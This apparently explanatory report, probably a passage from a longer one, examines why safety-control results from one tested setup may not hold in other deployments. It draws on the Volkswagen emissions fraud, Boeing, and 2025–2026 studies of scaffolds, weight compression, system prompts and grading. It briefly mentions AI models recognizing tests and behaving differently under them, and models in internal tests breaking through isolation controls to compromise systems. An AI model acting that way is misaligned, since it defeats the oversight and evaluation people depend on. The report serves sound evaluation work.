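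Volkswagen added the steering wheel check later. In 2012, parts began to fail in some customers' cars, and engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They changed the software to start cars in road mode and to check whether the steering wheel was being turned, since nobody turns it when a car is on rollers. Volkswagen also installed the change in existing cars and told customers and regulators that it was an improvement.

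Thompson, Carder and colleagues at West Virginia University exposed the difference by putting the measuring equipment in the car. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), they drove three diesels over five routes in California. Two were Volkswagens that had met the limit on the rollers. On the road, one exceeded it by 15 to 35 times and the other by 5 to 20 times. The researchers had checked the cars for fault codes and found none. They also drove with warm engines, so the extra pollution from a cold engine could not explain the results.

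The third car, from another manufacturer, met the limit on every route except the hilly one, where it emitted about 10 times the limit. A high reading on the road therefore does not prove cheating, since a control that was not designed to cheat may still work poorly on steep hills. Thompson and colleagues drew no conclusions beyond the three cars.

The road test revealed a gap but not the reason for it. Volkswagen staff learned of the results in March 2014, and for more than a year they offered regulators technical fixes and false explanations. The agency issued its violation notice in September 2015 and announced a week later that it would screen cars for such software. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three crimes and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

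Systems can also behave differently under test without anyone intending it. A vendor's support team may watch a trial closely and correct mistakes by hand, and some AI models can recognize a test even though nobody programmed them to.

### Honest and deceptive causes

Most of these failures can happen without bad intent, though Volkswagen's software was a deliberate fraud. Boeing's supplier was fixing a different fault, the Ariane engineers trusted software that had worked for years, and the building firm wanted its accounts in one place. A vendor that shows its best setup may be hiding the other 19, or may never have thought they were relevant.

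Nobody can tell these cases apart from the demonstration, because it succeeds in all of them. A clean diesel and a cheating Volkswagen both pass the emissions test on the rollers, and repeating the test doesn't help to distinguish them, as with the 1,000 payment attempts. A competent cheat will design the system to exploit this.

Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as the code, the e-mails and what the maker did after learning of the fault. Intent can also change over time. The House Committee found no sign that, in July 2015, anyone at Boeing understood what the software fix had done. But after discovering the fault in August 2017, Boeing put off the repair until 2020 and kept delivering aircraft. One employee suggested a bulletin telling pilots what they might be missing. Boeing drafted a different notice for airlines but never sent it. In August 2018 it gave Lion Air a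 manual that still described a working alert, and it informed the FAA only after the crash that October.

The Committee calls this concealment. Boeing replies that its internal review found no effect on safety and that its senior leaders did not know. The Committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, but the main dates come from documents that Boeing and its supplier provided. The alert was inoperative both before and after August 2017, so no test of the display could have shown when the mistake became concealment.

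An evaluator can reject a claim about untested deployments without deciding whether the vendor meant to deceive. Intent matters more when deciding how far to rely on the vendor's help. An honest vendor's list of settings and known faults is the quickest way to learn what might go wrong. If deception is possible, the evaluator should choose the deployments and the timing, keep the test cases secret and measure the harm with independent instruments, as Thompson and colleagues did. This costs more, but it also catches unintentional faults.

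| Cause | Sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The control is missing, off or tied to an option | It never triggers, even when it should | Trigger it on purpose in the configurations customers have, including the one with no extras, and repeat after every change |
| New surroundings break an assumption | Failures begin when size, speed or load goes beyond the tested range | Run the real component with full-size, realistic inputs from the new setting |
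| Operators loosen it | Settings differ from the default; approvals arrive too fast to be careful | Measure misses and false alarms together at the settings in use, months after installation |
| Actions take an unwatched route | The harm appears in outside records but not in the control's log | Try every route to the harm, then compare the log with an independent record such as a bank statement |
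| The maker picked or tuned the demonstration | Nobody reports how many setups the maker tried; scores fall on new cases or in other deployments | Freeze the configuration, use new cases and draw deployments at random |
| The system behaves differently under test | Results in ordinary use are much worse than in the official test | Measure during ordinary use, with independent instruments and without a recognizable test pattern |

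## What happens to AI safety scores when the setup changes

Experimenters can change one part of a system, keep the rest the same and measure safety again, whereas accident investigators have to work out afterwards which change made a control fail. Several groups ran such experiments in 2025 and 2026, varying the scaffold, the weight compression or the system prompt. They mostly scored a model's written answers, so their results apply more to trained refusals and habits than to filters or approval steps.

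### The same questions through three scaffolds

Gringras put 2,617 test questions to six models that were among the leading ones in February 2026. The models answered in a plain direct call and again through three scaffolds:

- In ReAct, the model reasons, may call a simple tool such as a calculator, reads the result and repeats this up to five times.
- In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticizes the first copy's answer, and the first copy may then revise it once.
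- In map-reduce, the model splits the question into sub-questions, separate calls answer them, and a last call combines the answers.

The questions came from four benchmarks. They cover social bias, common misconceptions, sycophancy (the habit of agreeing with whatever the user seems to think), and whether a model refuses unsafe requests without also refusing harmless ones that sound alarming. After Gringras removed faulty records, 60,112 scored answers remained.

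Across all benchmarks and models, 75.9% of answers to direct calls were safe, compared with 75.1% for ReAct, 75.0% for the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6% for map-reduce. Map-reduce lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 percentage points compared with direct calls (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1), or one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions. "Unsafe" answers include errors as mild as repeating a popular myth.

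| Model | Safe answers, direct call | Change with map-reduce (points) | Resisted sycophancy, direct call | Resisted sycophancy, map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −15.5 | 49.0% | 32.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | −15.1 | 34.6% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −6.9 | 42.5% | 45.8% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −6.1 | 32.2% | 33.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | +0.8 | no data | no data |
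| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +0.9 | 11.0% | 29.8% |

On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Opus's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The average over the five models with data rose by only 0.4 points, so anyone who saw only the average would conclude that map-reduce has almost no effect on sycophancy.

One possible reason is that some sub-questions repeat details about the user. The sycophancy questions begin with a description of the user, which often reveals the user's politics or values. Opus carried such details into its sub-questions half the time, and Llama 4 did so a quarter of the time. When its sub-questions included these details, Opus resisted agreeing with the user in 18.7% of answers, compared with 46.0% when they did not. Gringras found this pattern after the fact, and it does not prove that the details caused the sycophancy.

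The fourth benchmark comes closest to testing a safety control, because it includes unsafe requests that the model should refuse. Its combined score rose by 8.4 points under map-reduce, but three quarters of its requests are ones the model should answer, so a model can raise its score by refusing less. Llama 4 refused 94.4% of the unsafe requests in direct calls but only 83.2% through map-reduce.

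Gringras built simple versions of these scaffolds, without web search, memory or the ability to take actions, so a commercial product could behave differently. Another weakness is that Gringras developed the test software mainly with the help of Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. When Opus 4.6 is excluded from the results, the average loss from map-reduce is 5.6 points.

### When a small difference counts as no difference

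Gringras calls ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold "equivalent" to direct calls in a technical sense. An ordinary significance test checks whether the difference could be zero. If it could, people often conclude that nothing changed, but a very small test will nearly always produce that result.

Suppose the office-agent vendor tries 50 payments in each of two setups, and the control stops 45 in both. The measured difference is zero, but its 90% confidence interval runs from about −10 to +10 percentage points, so the control could perform much worse in one setup than in the other.

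Equivalence testing puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that nothing changed. The tester first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out both a fall and a rise larger than the margin. Running each test at the 5% level gives the same answer as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin.

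Gringras set the margin at 2 points before collecting data. The interval for ReAct ran from −1.19 to −0.30 and the one for the multi-agent scaffold from −1.37 to −0.28, so both were within the margin. Neither interval includes zero, so both scaffolds probably lower the average score, but by too little to matter under this margin.

Even if the vendor's two setups showed no measured difference, each would need about 1,200 attempts to pass with the same two-percentage-point margin. The margin also has to reflect how much harm a failure would cause. Two points may be tolerable for a quiz about myths, but for payments that margin would allow up to 20 more unapproved transfers per 1,000 attempts.

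A scaffold can match direct calls on average but still differ from them on individual benchmarks. When Gringras compared each scaffold with direct calls on each benchmark, only 4 of the 12 comparisons showed equivalence. The multi-agent scaffold raised the score on misconceptions by 4.1 points but cut accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on bias questions whose text contained the answer, and these changes partly cancelled in the average.

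### How map-reduce lost the answer options

Much of the 7.3-point loss seems to come from a mismatch between the scaffold and the test. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice. When map-reduce splits a question, the calls that answer the sub-questions usually don't receive the answer options. The last call receives the full question, but it has to choose an option based on answers that were usually produced without those options.

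Gringras checked this by recording what each call received. Answer options appeared in 75 of the 150 inputs to the splitting step, since some questions had none. The options reached 0 of 150 first workers, 3 of 148 second workers and 5 of 125 third workers.

Gringras then pasted the options back into every worker's instructions and retested five models on 200 questions about bias and misconceptions. Together, the five models gave 854 safe answers out of 1,000 in direct calls, 681 through ordinary map-reduce and 784 through map-reduce with the options restored. Restoring the options recovered 103 of the 173 lost safe answers, or about 60%. It recovered 29 of the 32 lost by Opus but none of the 15 lost by Llama 4. The workers were also told to consider the options, and that instruction may have helped by itself.

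A company whose users type free-form questions has no answer options to lose, so the 7.3 points probably overstate its problem. Splitting a request could still drop something else, such as a spending limit in the second half. The scaffold's name doesn't reliably indicate this risk. In a small trial with DeepSeek on 50 bias questions, Gringras's map-reduce lowered accuracy by 28 points. A version built with LangChain, a popular toolkit, let its workers see the original question and lowered accuracy by 4 points.

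### Scores that move when the model does not

A safety score depends on the grading method and on the form of the question, including any answer options, and a new setup can change both.

Gringras gave five models the same questions in multiple-choice form and in open form. On the sycophancy questions, the share of good answers was 33.7% with options and 53.3% without. GPT-5.2 came first in the multiple-choice form with 57.1%, ahead of Opus with 42.1%, but Opus led by 75.0% to 60.0% in the open form. A program graded the multiple-choice answers and a language model graded the open ones, so these gaps combine the effects of format and grading.

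In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) isolated the effect of grading. They collected answers from 13 open models to the requests in five safety benchmarks, then graded every answer with all five benchmarks' scoring methods. For one benchmark's requests, that benchmark's own method rated about 97% of the answers unsafe, while the other four methods rated 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% of the same answers unsafe.

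The strictest method counts almost any answer to a forbidden request as unsafe, while the most lenient counts only answers that give specific harmful details. Either definition can be reasonable. But if a vendor scores the demonstration with the lenient method and a customer scores the deployment with the strict one, the customer could find a gap of 85 points even if nothing is wrong with the deployment.

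Using the same method for both setups removes that problem, but the method may still work less well in one of them. Some evaluators detect refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". A scaffold makes answers longer and adds a lot of reasoning, which such a search can wrongly count as partial compliance. Gringras compared keyword scoring with a language-model judge on five exploratory findings and found that keyword scoring would have created, reversed or overstated four of them. One result for DeepSeek changed from a fall of 14.2 points to a rise of 3.6.

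The way an evaluator counts unreadable answers can also change the result. When run through ReAct, Gemini gave 3.4% of its multiple-choice answers in a form the grading program could not read. ReAct lowered Gemini's score by 1.6 points if those answers count as unsafe, but raised it by 0.6 points if the evaluator leaves them out. An unreadable answer may well be a failure for a customer, so the evaluator should report both figures.

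### Storing the weights in fewer bits

Customers often run models with 4-bit weights, which take up about a quarter of the memory of the usual 16-bit ones. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, tested the effect on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They gave each version 300 requests per test and had another language model judge the answers. With 4-bit weights, the model complied with 53.67% of deceptive requests, up from 42.67%, and with 19.00% of unsafe requests, up from 14.67%. With AWQ, a different compression method that usually also stores weights in 4 bits, it complied with 11.00% of unsafe requests.

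With only 300 requests, some of these changes could be luck. For two rates p₁ and p₂, each measured on n requests, the standard error of the difference is

√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n],

and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction.

| Change from the 16-bit original | Difference (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive requests, 4-bit | +11.0 | +3.1 to +18.9 |
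| Unsafe requests, 4-bit | +4.3 | −1.6 to +10.3 |
| Unsafe requests, AWQ | −3.7 | −9.0 to +1.7 |

Only the first interval excludes zero. Agnihotri and colleagues compared three compressed versions with the original on two safety tests. Across all six comparisons, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap as large as the first one is at most about 4%. The evidence that deception rose is therefore fairly good, but the two differences on unsafe requests could each be zero. Reducing the uncertainty on unsafe requests to plus or minus 2 points would take about 2,700 requests per version.

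These intervals treat the two sets of answers as independent. Since every version received the same requests, comparing the answers request by request would probably be more precise.

The 8-point gap between ordinary 4-bit weights and AWQ on unsafe requests has an interval of about 2 to 14 points, so two customers who both say they run "the 4-bit version" may have different refusal rates. The choice of test also matters. An evaluator who repeated only a multiple-choice test of truthfulness would have reported no change, because the 4-bit model scored 51.86% and the original 51.47%.

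A compressed model can also look more dangerous than it is. When Agnihotri and colleagues tested a model with 1.7 billion weights instead of 4 billion, unsafe compliance rose from 56.67% to 77.56% after compression. But they classed 42% of the 4-bit model's answers as incoherent because they were so repetitive, compared with 3% before compression. When asked for a cruel insult, for example, the model rambled about "insinuations". Some of the rise probably comes from incoherent answers that the judge misclassified as compliance.

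In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026) applied five compression methods to three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. One method broke Google's Gemma model, which then produced only invalid or irrelevant text. Two standard tests still scored the model as giving harmful answers 100% of the time. The researchers looked at the text and excluded that combination of model and method.

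In the other 14 combinations, changes in English were mostly small and went in both directions. On a test of 939 instructions that a model should refuse, Gemma's rate of harmful answers rose from 5.4% to between 7.7% and 8.3%, while the rates for Llama and Qwen changed by less than one percentage point.

Losses were larger in Korean and Arabic than in English. A 4-bit compression method called GPTQ reduced Llama's safe answers from 31.9% to 15.3% in Arabic and from 15.2% to 6.9% in Korean, compared with a fall from 83.3% to 78.7% in English. Al Hakim and colleagues counted nonsensical answers separately from safe and harmful ones, so some of the lost safe answers may have become nonsensical rather than harmful. Still, a vendor that tests a compressed model only in English could miss most of the damage.

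An older Llama model showed larger changes. In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested four compression methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat and on the same Gemma model that Al Hakim and colleagues used. With the same sampling settings (which control how much chance enters into the choice of each word), compressing Llama to 4 bits with AWQ raised its rate of harmful answers from 29.8% to 42.4%, or about 13 points. The tables also list a rate of 0.3% for the original Llama, but the researchers measured it with different sampling settings, so comparing it with the 42.4% would wrongly attribute a 42-point increase to compression.

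Chen and colleagues' other three methods also retrain the model a little, using example conversations. With ten harmless examples, harmful answers from the 4-bit Llama rose from 0.3% to between 16.9% and 42.3%, depending on the method. Part of that rise may come from the retraining rather than the lower precision. A customer may say they "quantized the model" whether or not they also retrained it, so an evaluator needs to know which method and what data they used.

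All three studies tested models with 8 billion weights or fewer. Al Hakim and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger models behaved more consistently across compression methods, so applying these percentages to a leading commercial model would be a mistake.

### Changing the operator's instructions

If a new system prompt makes a model refuse more unsafe requests, the model may have become better at recognizing them, more inclined to refuse requests of any kind, or both. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) separated these two effects in 13 models.

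The 72 system prompts written for the study fell into eight families with different priorities. One family instructed the model to answer directly where possible, another to refuse harmful requests, and another to ask when the user's intent was unclear. Each family had vague and detailed versions. Ten open models responded to the same 850 requests, 600 unsafe and 250 safe, under every prompt.

The analysis uses signal detection theory, which researchers also apply to eyewitnesses picking out a suspect. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and F the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then

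d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

A higher d′ means the model's refusals better separate unsafe requests from safe ones. A lower c means the model refuses more readily, whether or not the request is safe.

The prompts mainly changed c, the models' threshold for refusing. Average c was 0.553 under the prompts that favoured answering and 0.302 under those that favoured refusing, and all 13 models had a lower c under the prompts that favoured refusing. Average d′, which measures how well the models tell the requests apart, stayed between 2.25 and 2.46 across the prompt families. More detailed prompts also made models readier to refuse, but did not reliably improve their ability to tell the requests apart.

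A model with a d′ of 2.4, which is close to the average, would refuse about 74% of unsafe requests and 4.0% of safe ones with the answering prompts' c. With the refusing prompts' c, it would refuse about 82% of unsafe requests and 6.7% of safe ones.

A vendor can therefore improve its demonstration results by writing a strict prompt and testing it only on unsafe requests. Customers who find the product too strict will loosen the prompt, as hospitals did with their alerts, and lose some of the protection. An evaluator who measures both rates can tell whether a change affected the system's strictness or its ability to distinguish safe from unsafe requests. Choosing a different model affected that ability much more than rewriting the prompt did, with d′ ranging from 0.98 to 3.02 among the ten open models.

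These results have limitations. Cost restricted testing of the three leading commercial models to 28 to 30 requests each. When Gupta and Tanwisuth limited all 13 models to the same 28 requests, the prompts still affected c more than d′, but only 8 of those requests were unsafe. An automated judge labelled the answers. Only one person checked its labels, on 105 answers, and agreed with 68.6% of them. Most of the disagreements were over answers that offered a safe alternative. Each prompt also had a single priority, while a real company's prompt may contain several that conflict.

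### Four choices, one at a time

Real deployments differ in several ways at once, but each experiment in *Toward Agentic Governance* (Zhang, Chu and Krishnan, 2026) changes one choice and holds the others as steady as possible. The four choices are the model version, whether the model's weights are public, the provider and the system prompt. The paper nevertheless describes the study as varying all four jointly.

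Researchers showed AI agents a forum post and a user's reply challenging it, then recorded whether the agent engaged with the challenge or declined to act. Declining is not inherently safer, so the results measure how consistently the agents behaved, not harm.

Moving from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 raised the share of declined challenges from 12.6% to 40.5%, but the size of the rise depended heavily on the forum. It was 50.3 points in a Reddit community for idle thoughts and 3.3 points in one about building computers. The two Claude versions differed by 25 points in the computer-building community and by almost nothing on a second forum site. The 25-point difference is weak evidence about versions because it comes from a small sample, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of it to the surrounding software and instructions.

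The system prompt results are the most useful for testing a control. When the prompt told the agents to decline every challenge, four models did so at least 99.9% of the time, while Claude declined 93.5% and Llama 3.1 8B declined 94.2%. Llama's true rate is probably higher, because five of the ten apparent failures checked were polite refusals that the scoring program had missed. But if the office-agent vendor's approval rule were only a sentence in the system prompt, the vendor could not assume that it would work equally well after changing models.

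The comparisons between providers, and between models with public and private weights, are harder to interpret. Each provider served different models, so the results don't show whether one model behaves differently at two hosting companies. Auditors of live services can test that. The models with public weights were also much smaller than the others, which could explain some of the difference.

Changing one choice at a time can also miss effects that appear only when choices are combined. Four choices with two options each produce 16 setups, but changing one choice at a time from a single starting setup tests only 5. Gringras tested every scaffold with every model and found that map-reduce makes Opus more sycophantic and Llama 4 less so. Testing map-reduce on Opus alone would have suggested that it makes models in general more sycophantic.

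### Could a fixed discount correct the score?

A buyer who has read these studies might want a rule of thumb, such as subtracting 7 points from any demonstration score. Gringras's six models allow a rough check of this rule. Suppose the buyer knows each model's direct-call score and that the customer uses map-reduce, and subtracts the average loss of 7.3 points.

The discount works well for GPT-5.2 and Mistral, with errors of 0.4 and 1.2 points. For the other four models, the corrected score is off by about 8 points: too high for Opus and DeepSeek, and too low for Llama 4 and Gemini. Averaged over all six models, the discount removes only a quarter of the error the buyer would make by using the direct-call scores unchanged. Even this test favors the discount, because the discount comes from the same models, scaffold and questions that it corrects.

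A scaffold can change one model's score a lot even when its average effect is small. In Gringras's data, the scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in results, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. The 0.5% reflects each scaffold's average effect over all models and benchmarks, so it leaves out changes that raise one model's score and lower another's. A customer runs one particular model and will get that model's change, which for Opus was a loss of 15.5 points.

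The buyer could instead subtract the worst loss anyone has measured. The largest in Gringras's study is 37.8 points, for DeepSeek on misconceptions under map-reduce. Subtracting that much would make nearly every product fail, including those that lose no points in use, and would still understate the loss when someone has switched a control off.

Better data on average losses would not solve this, as the office agent example shows. If the agent's control works in 1,400 of the 2,000 companies and stops nothing in the other 600, subtracting 30 points from the vendor's 100% gives the correct average of 70%, but the figure for each company is either 100% or 0%.

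A measured correction can be sound in the narrow case where the model, scaffold code, compression method, questions and scoring all match those in the study that produced it. Outside that case, these experiments are more useful for deciding what to check. An evaluator has good reason to ask a customer about the scaffold, compression method, users' language and system prompt, and then to rerun the test in the customer's own setup.

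## Stating the claim and deciding whether one setup can stand for the rest

Rerunning a safety test at every customer is expensive, so the evaluator first writes down exactly what the maker tested and claims no more than that. The evaluator also checks whether any argument can extend the result to untested deployments before rerunning the test.

### Recording the tested setup

A good record would let a stranger rebuild the setup. The office-agent vendor's record might look like this (the whole example is invented).

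| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact dated version, the company hosting it, and the dates of the test |
| Instructions and software | Full text of the system prompt; version of the scaffold |
| Settings in effect | Approval on for every payment, confirmed by triggering it |
| Connected tools | One bank connection; no accounting package |
| Surroundings | Practice inbox of 200 e-mails, all in English; two users |
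| People | Two of the vendor's engineers configured the agent and watched the test |
| Discarded versions | Seven earlier system prompts, with the result of each |
| Attempts | 1,000, with a list of how they differed and what counted as a failure |

The settings are easy to get wrong because people tend to copy them from a file. *Silent Success* (2026) collects nine cases in which people accepted a description of a system as evidence of its state. In one, a release check passed although some of its tests had never run. In another, people relied on a stored configuration value. Nine cases are too few to show how common the problem is, but triggering the control and watching what happens is an easy way to avoid it.

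*SINGED* (2026), a study of whether AI agents install and run software safely, is a good example of how to record versions. It used a frozen file for each agent configuration, listing the exact model name and a hash of each piece of supporting software. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so a changed file gets a different code.

The record should also include the language used. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) found that translating an agent's test environment was associated with a change in how often its runs broke down. The effect of translating three documents together did not equal the sum of the effects of translating each one separately.

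Vendors are most likely to leave out the discarded versions. *From Proposal to Verified Effect* (2026), which describes a system for running AI agents, discloses that its developers looked at some of the test cases while tuning, so readers can expect lower scores on new cases.

### Wording the claim

With this record, the vendor could write: "Between 2 and 6 March, in our own test office, the approval step stopped all 1,000 unapproved payments we attempted through the bank connection." The record supports this claim, but not the broader claim that the product "never pays without approval".

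Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that anyone who calls an AI system aligned, meaning that it behaves as people intend, should name the level at which they collected the evidence. They distinguish four:

- The model level covers what training put into the model.
- The response level covers its answers to fixed inputs.
- The interaction level covers how it behaves over a longer exchange, such as whether it asks about an unclear request.
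- The deployment level covers the whole system at work in an organization, with its rules and human oversight.

Most of the reviewed tests assess individual responses, but the claims people want to make are about deployments. Adding more tests of the same kind only provides more evidence about individual responses.

Naming the level would not be enough for the office-agent vendor. Its engineers tested a complete system operating in an office, but no customer has the same office. Vishwarupe and colleagues also ask for a statement of which deployed configurations the evidence supports, and the vendor could truthfully list only its own.

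### One failure and a thousand passes

Because the website's promise uses the word "never", one confirmed unapproved payment at any customer would disprove it, but no number of stopped payments could prove it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on the philosopher Karl Popper and recommends treating safety claims as conjectures that must survive severe tests, meaning tests that a false claim would probably fail. The vendor's 1,000 attempts severely tested the bank connection in its own office but did not test a customer's accounting package.

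A single failure can also be enough to act on. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a model that provides usable help with building a chemical weapon. One verified instance may justify restricting access, even if nobody knows how often it happens.

A control can pass every test and still fail several times a day across a large deployment. Suppose that all 2,000 companies matched the test office exactly and that each company's agent attempted one unapproved payment a day. The 1,000 test attempts without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of about 0.3%, which would let through about six unapproved payments a day across all the companies.

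For claims about rates, though, a clean result can be more informative than a failure. Suppose the vendor wants to know whether the control in its office fails in 1% of attempts or only 0.1%. A clean run of 1,000 attempts is about 8,500 times as probable at the lower rate. A run with at least one failure is only 1.6 times as probable at the higher rate, because even at 0.1% there is a 63% chance of at least one failure in 1,000 attempts.

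Kaur makes the general point that above a harm rate the tester can calculate beforehand, a clean result is stronger evidence than a result showing harm. Below that rate, no test of feasible size gives much reassurance. The vendor should therefore decide before testing whether it is claiming that the harm never occurs or that it stays below a stated rate.

### What a security certificate covers

Security certification deals with this problem by naming the configuration. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard, an accredited laboratory tests a product such as a firewall or router against a list of claims written by its vendor. More than thirty countries recognize the certificates. *SoK* (Patel, 2026) explains that a certificate applies to one version of the product in one "evaluated configuration", which the laboratory sets up by following the vendor's guide.

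The vendor's document also makes assumptions about the environment the product will run in. For example, it may rely on the customer's company directory to handle logins, so the laboratory assumes the directory works and does not test it. Each assumption can be reasonable, but enough of them leave the laboratory little to evaluate.

Customers can easily end up outside the evaluated configuration. The instructions for setting it up are in a separate supplement, and an administrator who works from the ordinary manual may run the product for years without knowing that the supplement exists. A setting may also revert when the device restarts. Installing a security patch changes the certified version, and certification is slower than patching. Until the patched version is certified, the customer has to choose between certified software with a known vulnerability and patched software without a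 certificate. Patel, who used to evaluate products at one American laboratory, does not estimate how common these problems are.

In a well-known example from an older American scheme, Windows NT 3.5 gained a government security rating in 1995 that applied only to computers with no network connection, although Microsoft sold one edition as a network server.

Patel's most useful proposal is a command that reports whether a device is in the evaluated configuration. The office agent could have a similar status page that shows a manager which payment tools go through the approval step.

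### Matching a published evaluation to a running AI service

The buyer of a certified router can at least look up which version the laboratory tested, but this is much harder for AI services. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, an audit presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reviewed public documents from 13 providers (seven model developers and six model hosts). The auditors looked for a "chain of custody", a documented link from a published safety evaluation to the system that customers use.

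None of the 13 had a complete chain. Their documents did not consistently identify the version evaluated, let customers see which version was running, or explain which changes would trigger a new evaluation. This does not show that any provider serves a different model from the one it tested. Providers may keep good private records, but customers cannot check them.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found the same gap at nine model developers, seven of which publish safety figures. For example, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but customers call dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the report does not match the two sets of names. Anthropic came closest to linking its published results to the running service because it named a fixed version that customers can call, but outsiders still could not confirm that the service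 matched that version.

One name can also refer to many different models. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. The hosting company Replicate has a better system that identifies each version by a hash, so an evaluator who records the hash can check later that the version is still the same.

The ICML audit also included a small test of DeepSeek V3 at different endpoints, the addresses to which customers' software sends requests. The model behaved differently at different endpoints, so a customer who knows only the name "DeepSeek V3" does not know exactly how the model will behave.

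The test cannot show why the endpoints differed. One host might have compressed the weights, added a hidden system prompt or a filter, or served another version. Nothing public tied the services to a particular evaluated version, so the auditors could not separate these causes or tell which endpoint, if any, matched a published evaluation. A test of one model also does not show how common such differences are.

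Asking the model for an explanation may not help. *The name is not the model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares two routes to a model through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to hosting companies. About one in ten refusals on one route, and none on the other, cited a numbered "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that was not in the logged system prompt. The model may have invented the rule, or a hidden layer of the service may have added it, and the caller cannot tell which.

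### When all deployments are identical and locked

Once the claim is written down, the evaluator can ask whether the other deployments need testing. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) takes the strictest approach and never counts evidence from one deployment towards another. That is a sensible default, but there are four arguments for making an exception.

In the simplest case, all copies are the same in everything the control depends on and nobody can change them, so testing one copy tests them all. A sealed smoke alarm with a built-in battery comes fairly close to this.

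"Everything" has to include the system's surroundings, as the Ariane 5 accident showed. Some AI systems also keep learning while they serve users, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes, so they have no fixed version to lock.

If a lock allows updates, it holds only until the next update. According to *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, tests of a model's visible answers cannot guarantee that the model will still behave well after an update. An update to the model could also disable a separate filter. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues studied filters that work on embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent text. Shifting the embeddings by about one degree lowered the filters' score for telling safe from unsafe text from 85% to 50%, which is no better than chance.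 In 72% of the resulting mistakes, the filters still assigned high confidence to their answers. Sahoo and colleagues simulated these shifts, so real updates may do less damage.

The office-agent vendor cannot use this argument, because each of its 2,000 customers chooses its own settings. It could lock part of the product by removing the option to turn approvals off. But customers could still connect an accounting package that bypasses the approval step.

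### When the tested setup is the worst case

Engineers often test a product under harsher conditions than it will meet in use. A control that stops 99% of attempts in such a test should do at least as well elsewhere, provided the test conditions are the harshest for that control, including when several settings change together. This is difficult to establish for AI systems because the same scaffold can improve one model's results and worsen another's, as Gringras found.

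AI developers use a version of this argument when they test a model with its safeguards removed. If the model cannot help anyone build a weapon even then, it hardly matters how well the safeguards work, but if it can, someone still has to test them. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites internal OpenAI tests from July 2026 in which models broke through isolation controls and compromised some of the company's research systems and those of third parties. The tests ran without the safeguards of OpenAI's deployed products, so they do not show how often those products would fail.

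Some companies have published only half of the necessary evidence. According to *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the research organization FAR.AI, Anthropic reported on versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that refused less than usual, while Google reported on Gemini 1.5 only with its safeguards in place.

A permissive test can also leave the control untested. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for programming agents, lets them act without human approval. This may be a harsh test of the agent's own judgement, but it provides no evidence about the approval step, because that step never runs.

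The worst case for the payment agent is a company that has set approvals to "never", where the control stops 0% of unapproved payments. A claim that covers every customer can therefore guarantee only a 0% success rate, which is useless. To guarantee more, the vendor must first exclude such companies from its claim. Then it could replace its test office, which was close to the easiest case, with the hardest one the claim still allows, where every payment route is connected, the inbox is enormous and the system prompt discourages the agent from interrupting staff.

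If nobody knows which combination is worst, the evaluator can try every combination from a short list. *EpiSEM-Bench* (2026) does this by withholding each combination of the facts an agent needs to act safely, which shows whether the agent fails only when facts are missing or even when it has them all.

### When a proof covers every configuration

A mathematical proof can cover more cases than anyone could test. The best-known example in software is the proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that keeps other programs apart). The computer-checked proof shows that the kernel's code does what its specification requires.

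The seL4 project publishes a list of verified configurations. The proofs apply to particular processor types and build settings, and some processors have more proven properties than others. A customer who builds the kernel with an unlisted option may be running nearly the same code without the proof. Even for a listed configuration, the proof assumes, among other things, that the hardware works correctly.

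*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) distinguishes establishing a guarantee under stated assumptions from justifying reliance on it in a particular application. Each deployment needs its own justification, because a proof cannot show that its assumptions hold there.

*AI Harness* (2026) proves that an AI agent will complete its tasks safely if the surrounding software meets certain requirements, then tests what happens when one is not met. With every requirement met, the agent completed all 428 tasks and the software verified each one. Without the step that checks whether an action took effect, the agent still completed 410 tasks, but nobody could certify them, because the agent received the same reply whether or not its action had gone through. If the action was a payment, trying again might pay the supplier twice, and moving on might leave the bill unpaid.

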